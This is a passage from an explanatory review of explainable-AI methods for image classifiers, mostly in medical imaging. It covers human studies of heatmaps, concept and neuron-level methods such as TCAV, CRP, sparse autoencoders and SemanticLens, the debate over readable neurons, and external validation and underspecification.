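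*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and from three networks designed to be interpretable, one that produces heatmaps and two that compare parts of an image with parts of training images. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation, and they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and picked the right one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers hid the category names so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. A radiologist would normally know which disease the network had named, and might do better.

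### Helping clinicians decide

Results for medical decisions are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in 2025, reports that 76 dermatologists reached an average balanced accuracy of 79.9% with a network's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also had explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless lesions recognised as harmless. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and made no difference for 22.

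*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment with a similar system, found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to predictions among 116 participants. Predictions alone had raised accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. In both studies the explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's, so the results may not apply to ordinary heatmaps.

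A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a network's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was one more correct scan for every five surgeons, which was not statistically significant.

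These experiments mostly show how heatmaps affect people who work with a helpful network. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also tested bad networks. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Each clinician received predictions from a standard model for some cases and from deliberately biased models for others. A randomly chosen half of them also saw heatmaps. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

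| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians with heatmaps did 2.3 points better on the biased models than those without, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have given some protection. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no model.

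The heatmaps did contain a warning. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over, and its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians saw these explanations and still followed the model. Lack of preparation may be part of the reason, since Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that models could be systematically biased. They were also diagnosing patients one at a time. An assessor who expected faults and looked at many heatmaps from the same model might have noticed that they highlighted bone.

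### Judging whether to use the network

Few experiments have asked people to judge a whole network. In the best known, by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants trusted the badly trained wolf classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions. That is the desired result, but Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the classifier had only two categories and an obvious bias. When Adebayo and colleagues planted faults in networks, people who saw heatmaps did not reject the faulty ones.

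Kim and colleagues asked participants to choose between a model with explanations and one without. Participants preferred the model with explanations, and the other model had to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch. A hospital with the same preferences could accept six more errors per hundred patients in exchange for explanations that barely help people recognise errors. Explanations may have other benefits that justify some loss of accuracy, but people's preference for a network with explanations is not evidence that the network is better.

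### Why viewers misjudge

One proposed cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief. A viewer who reads the label "lorikeet" and sees a highlighted bird finds what they expected, even if the bird is a bee-eater. Kim and colleagues designed their four-way choice to reduce this effect by making the viewer compare explanations for four competing labels.

Another is over-reliance, or accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. On the unaltered dog photographs, the network was right half the time, yet participants with only a confidence score accepted 66.7% of its labels. Those with Grad-CAM accepted 69.1%, and those with extremal perturbation 73.3%. The heatmap that ignores the classifier lowered acceptance to 62.7%, so adding a picture does not always increase trust. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its poor quality made viewers more sceptical.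 Over-reliance also occurs without any explanation, as the clinicians' 11.3-point loss from biased predictions alone shows.

Viewers can also mistake a location for a reason. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of highlighted fur, which may help explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". A viewer cannot tell from the heatmap which of these choices it explains. In the respiratory-failure experiment, a clinician had to see highlighted bone, think of low bone density, connect that with old age and realise that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. As Jabbour put it, "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

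Heatmaps also direct attention towards features with a specific location in the image. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked their participants which features the network was sensitive to. Features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 83.9% of the answers from people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of the answers from people who had not. The group without heatmaps more often mentioned the background or the colours. If the network depended on lighting or contrast, the heatmaps would have led people away from the right answer.

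### The medical debate

Critics had warned of such problems in medicine before most of these experiments. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises two influential articles from 2021. Boris Babic and colleagues called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold", because they rationalise a black box's output and give users only a substitute for understanding. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that a doctor should accept that output.

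Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but argue that they are still useful. Doctors' own explanations often do not match the mental process behind their judgements, and other doctors rely on those explanations anyway. The comparison has limits, because a colleague can question a doctor further and knows something of the doctor's record, while nobody can ask a heatmap a follow-up question. Hatherley and colleagues also make three positive claims that experiments can test.

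The first is that explanations improve functional understanding, the ability to predict how a system's output will change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in support. Alqaraawi and colleagues also found an improvement with heatmaps, but it was small and participants' predictions remained poor. Assessors also need this kind of understanding to foresee failures, which participants predicted least accurately.

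Their second claim, that explanations make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, has better support. In a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the black-box system alone. Participants with explanations were also more likely to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones, so the gain did not come from agreeing with the system more often. Heatmaps can therefore help, but the neurosurgeons' results and the biased models show that the benefit is not dependable. Hatherley and colleagues claim it only for some conditions.

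The last claim is that explanations give clinicians evidence to justify their decisions, especially alongside information about how the developers built and tested the system. For a convincing heatmap to count as evidence that a prediction is right, it must be more common for right predictions than for wrong ones:

odds after seeing it = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

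Kim and colleagues found that people were convinced by 60% of explanations for wrong predictions. If every explanation for a right prediction also convinced them, the ratio would be at most 1/0.6, or 1.67. For a network that is right 80% of the time, a convincing explanation would then raise the odds that the prediction is right from 4 to 6.7, and the probability from 80% to 87%. The true ratio is probably lower, because some explanations for right predictions will not convince people. The 60% figure comes from lay participants and several kinds of explanation, so radiologists might do better, but someone would have to measure this.

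To reduce over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest that software could make doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own diagnosis before seeing the network's, or could offer several explanations instead of one. These measures could improve decisions about individual patients, but they do little to help an assessor judge the network itself. Defenders of heatmaps concede that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal a network's use of spurious correlations. The critics' case is therefore strongest when someone offers heatmaps as proof that a network is sound. The best evidence for heatmaps comes from trained specialists using them to check individual predictions from a network that other tests have shown to be good.

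### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Such experiments are rare in comparison with the number of methods. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, with the help of a librarian. They counted in stages:

| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title or abstract contains terms such as "explainable AI" | 18,254 | 100% |
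| It also contains a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" | 253 | 1.39% |
| The paper is on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| The researchers tested their method on people | 128 | 0.70% |

Three people scored each of the 253 papers. The search covered preprints but left out reviews, workshop papers and papers in other languages.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that passed the second search, so they missed any user experiment whose title and abstract lacked the search phrases. Those phrases paired words such as "user" with "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not with "study", although "user study" is a common name for such experiments and the one Nguyen and colleagues use. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a test on lay users. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading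 conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five included an evaluation with users.

Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. The findings from their closer reading also do not depend on the size of the whole field. Of the 237 on-topic papers that mentioned human testing, 109 did not test their method on people. Among the 128 that did, 13 did not report the number of participants, and many recruited students for tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots. Many asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable. An assessor who hears that users have validated a heatmap method should therefore ask who the users were, which task they performed and whether the test included wrong predictions.

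## Examining the whole network instead of single images

Someone checking a network with heatmaps looks at one picture at a time and has to notice any fault unaided. Some researchers therefore use software to sort thousands of heatmaps. Others study the network's internal units, which take part in its predictions for many pictures. Whichever method they use, assessors need to know how much of the network's behaviour it covers.

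### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding fault in their aeroplane classifier with SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis. The program takes the pictures of one category and works in four steps:

1. It draws an LRP heatmap for each picture.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to one small size, which makes them quicker to compare.
3. It measures how similar the heatmaps are and sorts them into groups by a technique called spectral clustering.
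4. It picks out the well-separated groups and presents them to the user.

The user then inspects the groups and tests any suspicious strategy by editing pictures.

In its basic form, spectral clustering starts with a table W of the similarities between heatmaps. A second table, D, has each heatmap's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method then calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, numbers that summarise how the heatmaps are connected. The number of eigenvalues close to zero is the number of well-separated groups. Suppose the first two of four heatmaps have a similarity of 1, as do the last two, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The jump from 0.2 to 2.1, called an eigengap, indicates two groups.

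For the older classifier that recognised horses by a source tag, SpRAy found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide pictures

The tag appears twice because its position depends on the shape of the picture. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the evidence lies, so if a tag's position varied from picture to picture, SpRAy might scatter it over many groups or miss it. A person still has to decide whether hurdles are an acceptable sign of a horse.

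The aeroplane heatmaps had large eigengaps, which suggested that the deep network used several very different strategies. One group of heatmaps highlighted the padding at the image borders. A whole group like this is harder to dismiss than a few highlighted borders that someone notices when inspecting heatmaps by eye.

SpRAy can analyze every picture in a collection, and the size of a group gives a rough idea of how often the network uses a strategy. But SpRAy cannot find a strategy that the collection never triggers. Shrinking the heatmaps can also hide small marks. If a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels is reduced to a grid of 20 by 20, each cell is the average of about 125 pixels. A signal that affects the whole picture, such as the type of scanner, may leave no distinctive pattern in the heatmap.

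### Testing for a named concept

Concept methods address the problem that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. The best known is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018 and which produced the concept scores in the experiment with planted faults. From the user's example pictures, the software finds the direction v in one layer that stands for the concept. For each picture x of the category in question, it then calculates a directional derivative:

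S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the list of the layer's outputs for the picture, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those outputs into the category's score. S(x) is positive if moving the layer's outputs slightly towards the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the category's pictures for which S(x) is positive. For example, in a layer with two units, if the gradient ∇h is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so the picture counts towards the share.

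The TCAV score is the fraction of pictures in which a concept raises the network's output, regardless of how much. A concept that raises the output slightly in every picture therefore scores 1, the same as a concept that determines every answer. Even a meaningless direction can score far from one half, so the user has to compare the concept's score with those of directions from random sets of pictures. Like the plain gradient, TCAV can also miss a tag that has already pushed the output to its maximum.

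The larger limitation of TCAV is that someone must name each concept before testing for it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that TCAV does not examine the parts of the network that the expected concepts do not cover, and that these parts may contain other spurious signals. An assessor also cannot add up the TCAV scores for ten concepts to calculate how much of the network's behaviour is still unexplained.

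Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, does not require a list of concepts. It extends LRP by recording how much relevance arrives at each unit on the way back through the network. It can then pass back only the relevance that went through one chosen unit, which gives a heatmap for that unit. Suppose a picture has a score of 10 for "ox", of which 4 passes through a unit that responds to horns and 3 through one that responds to wheels. An ordinary heatmap would mix the two, but CRP separates them, so the user can see that almost a third of the score came through the wheel unit.

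Because the shares add up to the score, at least approximately, CRP also shows how much of the score the examined units don't account for. But each calculation covers only one image and has the same weaknesses as the LRP rules it uses. Someone also still has to work out what each unit responds to.

### Drawing what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation tries to show this directly, by producing a picture that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The software starts with random noise, calculates how each pixel affects the unit's output, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times:

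x* = the picture x that maximises [a(x) − λ · roughness(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's output. The second term stands for the various penalties that developers use to keep the picture from turning into static. A unit for the category "feather" may yield a swirl of feather-like shapes.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether such pictures represent what happens when a network processes photographs. They generated visualisations for the categories of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and fed them back into the network. If a visualisation of "cat" captures how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way through as real photographs of cats do. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation ρ between the activations and rescaled it:

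similarity = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same category, ρ_same compares photographs within a category, and ρ_diff compares photographs from different categories. For a visualisation of a cat, a value of 1 means that the network processes it like another photograph of a cat, and 0 means that the network processes it like a photograph from a different category, such as pizza.

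The similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a visualisation does not need the colours and textures of a photograph. But the middle layers include units that respond to parts of objects, and a useful picture of a cat should activate those. The experiment tested only the last-layer units of one network, so it does not rule out better results for other units.

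Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing what activates a unit most and least says little about its response to anything else. Suppose a unit takes a lesion x₁ and a hospital tag x₂ as its inputs, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Two possible units are

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when lesion and tag are at full strength, and their minimum of 0 when both are missing, so a perfect feature visualisation is the same for both. Yet for a sick patient without a tag, f returns 0.9 and g returns 0.1. In general, a person who knows only a function's extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between them. This holds for trained neural networks and even for weighted sums with more than one input, like these. Visualisation is reliable for much simpler functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

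The proof concerns the worst case, and people who use feature visualisation normally look at real photographs as well. Geirhos and colleagues recommend doing so, and advise using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations with little effect on how it handles photographs. An assessor should therefore not accept a vendor's visualisations as proof.

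### Units with several meanings

Describing a network unit by unit works best if each unit, or neuron, responds to one thing. Many seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if dogs activate only the first neuron, cars only the second, and flowers both. Somebody who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to dogs and flowers and would see no connection between them. A picture of a dog in a car would also activate both neurons, so the rest of the network would process it as a flower. This causes few errors if dogs and cars rarely appear together.

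*PURE*, by Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), separates a neuron's meanings by tracing which units in earlier layers activate it in each case. *NeuronScope* (2026) also separates a neuron's meanings, but in language models. It uses several AI agents to propose a list of meanings and revise it by checking the neuron's activations. In three open models, these lists matched the activations better than single descriptions did.

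Sparse autoencoders replace the neurons with a longer list of features. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's outputs h as a sum of directions d₁, d₂, … of length 1:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Training makes the following sum as small as possible, with every amount a_i zero or positive:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero, so each input activates only a few features. In the example, a flower produces the outputs (1, 1). Representing it as one dog plus one car would add 2 to the second term. A single flower feature, which points halfway between the two, would add only about 1.41, so training pushes the autoencoder towards using that feature. An influential early experiment, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), divided a layer of 512 neurons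 in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could interpret.

A developer can also test how much of a layer an autoencoder captures by putting ĥ in place of h, running the network again and measuring how much accuracy is lost. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, the features preserve most of what the layer contributes. But the average does not show which cases the network now gets wrong, and the lost four points could include most cases of one rare disease.

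An autoencoder may also find the wrong features. The usual summary scores often do not show whether a feature reflects something the network learned or a pattern already present in the data, so developers should also train an autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights. This check is similar to the randomisation test for heatmaps. Sparse autoencoders have also performed worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models, which is one reason Christopher Potts of Stanford University criticises the field in *Methodological disaster zone*.

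### A searchable index of neurons

A modern classifier has thousands of neurons, too many for a person to study one by one. SemanticLens hands most of this work to a second network, such as CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. For each neuron in the network under examination, the software

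1. finds the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments;
2. crops them to the part that activated it, using CRP;
3. feeds the crops to CLIP and averages the resulting lists into a single one, ϑ.

A user can then type "watermark", and the software finds the neurons whose ϑ is most similar to CLIP's list for that word. It can also label every neuron automatically from a list of terms. CRP also shows how strongly each neuron contributes to a given category.

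For an audit, the user lists valid and spurious concepts for a category. The software calculates how closely each neuron matches the nearest concept of each kind, after subtracting the neuron's similarity to an empty text. Ideally, the neurons that matter for the category match only valid concepts. Neurons that match neither list are candidates for inspection by hand. Flagging them is the main advance over TCAV, because they may reveal a concept that nobody thought of.

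Dreyer and colleagues audited a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For "ox", they found neurons that responded to horns and short, rough fur, and others that responded to carts, palm trees and Indian people, because many of the training photographs showed farmers at work. They checked the finding with pictures from an image generator. The network's score for "ox" reliably separated real oxen from pictures with only one of the spurious concepts, with an AUC above 0.98. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, which means that in about 9% of random pairs the picture without an ox scored higher than the one with a real ox. "Ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring categories for more than half of these pictures.

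In each of a further 26 ImageNet categories, the audit found at least one important neuron that did not match a valid concept. The network used snow to recognise a shovel and a child to recognise a screwdriver. It also used a neuron for people with dark skin to recognise a steel drum, which could point to unfair treatment in other uses. The result for all 26 categories depends partly on how a valid concept is defined, since snow is reasonable evidence for a shovel in a program that sorts holiday photographs. The main experiment that measured an effect on the output concerned the ox.

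The most informative audit for a hospital examined a VGG-16 melanoma classifier, using a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin. Some neurons matched features that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to rulers, blue plasters and reddish skin, and the classifier relied heavily on the plasters and reddish skin as signs that a lesion was not melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues tried two remedies. They switched off 40 neurons that the index had linked to spurious concepts, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. Separately, they removed affected pictures from the training data and retrained the network with artificial marks added to pictures at random.

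Both remedies slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures; for melanoma, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But switching off the neurons barely reduced the classifier's sensitivity to the marks. Accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by more than 20% when the researchers gave them a reddish tint. Only retraining greatly reduced this sensitivity. The index had correctly identified a fault, but most of the network's dependence on the marks must have involved neurons that were not on the list.

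One likely reason is that 30 pictures show only what a neuron responds to most strongly. A neuron that responds most to dark, ragged borders might also respond weakly to red skin, and many weak responses can add up to a wrong diagnosis. The labels also depend on CLIP, another opaque network. Even a good label can be incomplete. The article attributes both "long fur" and "Indian person" to neuron 179 in the same layer of the ResNet. Unless this is a misprint, one neuron has two descriptions that an audit would treat very differently.

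Dreyer and colleagues also measured how readable neurons are. They define clarity as the average similarity, as measured by CLIP or a comparable network, between the pictures that activate a neuron most. In experiments with more than 200 online participants, their measures correlated with people's judgements at over 0.74. Vision transformers and small convolutional networks tended to have less readable neurons than large, thoroughly trained convolutional ones, so an index is more useful to an assessor for some networks than for others.

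### The dispute over readable neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the American start-up Goodfire, published the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped to establish the view that many neurons mix unrelated concepts, and he now argues that he and others misread the evidence. thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in Inception-V1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks combine concepts arbitrarily. He looked at the pictures again and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell. These examples support the new description because it fits both what the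 neuron responds to and what it ignores.

He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts with one concept and grows related offshoots during training, as a branch grows twigs. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. His argument has four steps:

1. Networks learn by generalising, and superposition is rare enough to ignore.
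2. With modern tools and models, studying neurons therefore works much better than most people expect.
3. Each neuron that people understand makes the neighbouring ones easier to understand.
4. This might be most of what researchers need to understand networks, possibly soon.

He calls the last step highly speculative. His figures come from language models, and he describes the first set as preliminary:

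| Model | Neurons examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 out of 307,200 | About 70% have one main meaning |

The Qwen figures count a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, as "poles". In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. thezvi warns that this figure is not comparable with the later 90%, though some readers concluded that the share had jumped from one to the other. The figures concern different models, and "one main job, often with small related offshoots" is a generous standard. For GPT-2 XL alone, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the doubt is about what counts as one meaning.

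Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The step from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense as a history of the neuron, but nobody who knew only the first meaning would have predicted the last. If any chain of associations counts as one concept, almost any neuron would qualify as having a single meaning. A stricter test would give the descriptions to other people and ask them to predict the neurons' responses to new inputs, including weak responses.

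According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also objects that partly understanding what a neuron does is much easier than guaranteeing a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about the essay but acknowledges that Cammarata may well be wrong. It cites a warning from Chris Olah of Anthropic that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

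*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Cammarata's case. It found that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do. Researchers may therefore not need autoencoders to get a compact description, though the neurons in it can still be hard to describe.

The essay's percentages do not apply to a hospital's X-ray classifier. Cammarata himself argues that neurons in bigger models are narrower and easier to recognise, and Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons in small image classifiers are less readable. No technical paper with the details of the audits has appeared yet.

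### What a catalogue would have to cover

Suppose Cammarata's 90% did hold for an image classifier. The share of readable neurons is still not the share of behaviour that people can explain. If a diagnosis depends on 20 neurons, and each has a 90% chance of a clear description independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If neurons with two related functions count as well, the figure for each neuron rises to 97% and the chance to 54%. Real neurons are not independent, and some matter far more than others, so an assessor would do better to weight each neuron by its contribution to the output, as CRP allows. Even this can mislead. In the melanoma classifier, the researchers found neurons that were highly relevant to the fault, but switching them off left most of the fault in place.

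The best way to check a catalogue is therefore to make a prediction from it and test that prediction by running the network. If the catalogue implies that the classifier no longer uses skin colour, adding a reddish tint to the images should not change its diagnoses. Each test covers only one cue, which somebody has to choose.

Even a complete and correct catalogue would give the assessor only part of what they need to judge the network. It would help show whether the network relies on valid cues, and could reveal missing knowledge, as when Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. But two classifiers can have neurons for all the right signs of melanoma and weigh them differently, so that one misses twice as many cancers as the other. Dreyer and colleagues compare their goal to the way engineers verify the parts of an aeroplane, but even though engineers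 know what each part is for, they also test the finished aircraft in flight before it carries passengers.

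## Gathering evidence that does not depend on heatmaps

External validation tests a classifier on labelled images from a place that supplied none of its training data, and it is the closest available test to real-world use. Like most other tests of network quality, it doesn't require a heatmap.

### Testing at a new hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues ran what they believed was the first such test of networks that read X-rays, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They trained networks of one standard design on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested each network on X-rays of new patients from both hospitals and on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it.

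| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other one. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

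On a mixture of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on data from both reached an AUC of 0.931, far above its result at either hospital alone. The reason is that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. If someone randomly draws one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the mixture, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH almost three quarters of the time. A program that ranks X-rays only by hospital orders all those pairs correctly, and by guessing it gets half of the pairs from a single hospital right. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for such a program.

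The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, which is no lower than its result at either of its own hospitals. The paper describes the drop from 0.931 on the mixed test as a loss of performance in Indiana, but the mixed test had mainly exaggerated how good the network was. An assessor should therefore ask for results from each hospital separately.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested whether networks use the hospital as a cue. They assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the mixed test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the mixed test but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The gain on the mixed test clearly did not carry over to Indiana, but the size of the harm there is uncertain because the two Indiana figures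 have wide, overlapping confidence intervals.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering a single marker would not have removed the cue. Training and using a network at one hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 images, because the two departments used different manufacturers' scanners. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

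In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme case, the COVID-19 classifiers that relied on the left and right markers printed on X-rays and lost half their performance at other hospitals. The positive and negative training images came from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers expected better results from a second collection, in which both kinds of X-ray came from one region of Spain, but networks trained on it also did badly elsewhere. Using simpler networks did not help. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) likewise found high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on others.

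A network's performance can also fall when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the set used to develop it, with data up to February 2021, and 0.67 on the other set, with data up to January 2022.

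Good performance on external data is evidence that a network is stable, but it does not prove that the network uses valid cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If one sex is more common among the positive cases at every hospital tested, a network can use sex as a cue and still score well, but it would fail at a hospital where that pattern does not hold.

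### Networks with equal scores

External validation also applies only to the network that somebody tested. To see why another network from the same developer may behave differently, suppose that every training image of a lesion carries a hospital tag and no other image does. Let the lesion and the tag each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Any network of the form

f = w · lesion + (1 − w) · tag, with w between 0 and 1

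returns 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one, so all these networks get a perfect score on held-out data of the same kind. For a healthy patient with a tag, the output is 1 − w, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The data do not determine w, so it depends on accidents of training such as the random starting weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance on images that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Some images were ordinary test photographs severely degraded by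 software, and others came from ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
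| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

All 50 networks did much worse on most of the stress tests, and testing any one of them would have shown this. The evidence of underspecification is the differences between networks. On pixelated images, a network two standard deviations above the average would be right about 24.5% of the time, and one equally far below it about 15%. A network's ordinary score was a poor predictor of whether it would do better than the others on degraded images. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied little, but two networks still gave different labels to 51% of its photographs on average, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same categories. Larger networks with far more training data did better on average, but their accuracy on images with altered contrast still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

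Severely pixelated photographs are a harsh test, and few hospitals would use them. The researchers also found a smaller effect in a realistic setting. They tested ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more on these images than on the standard test set, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

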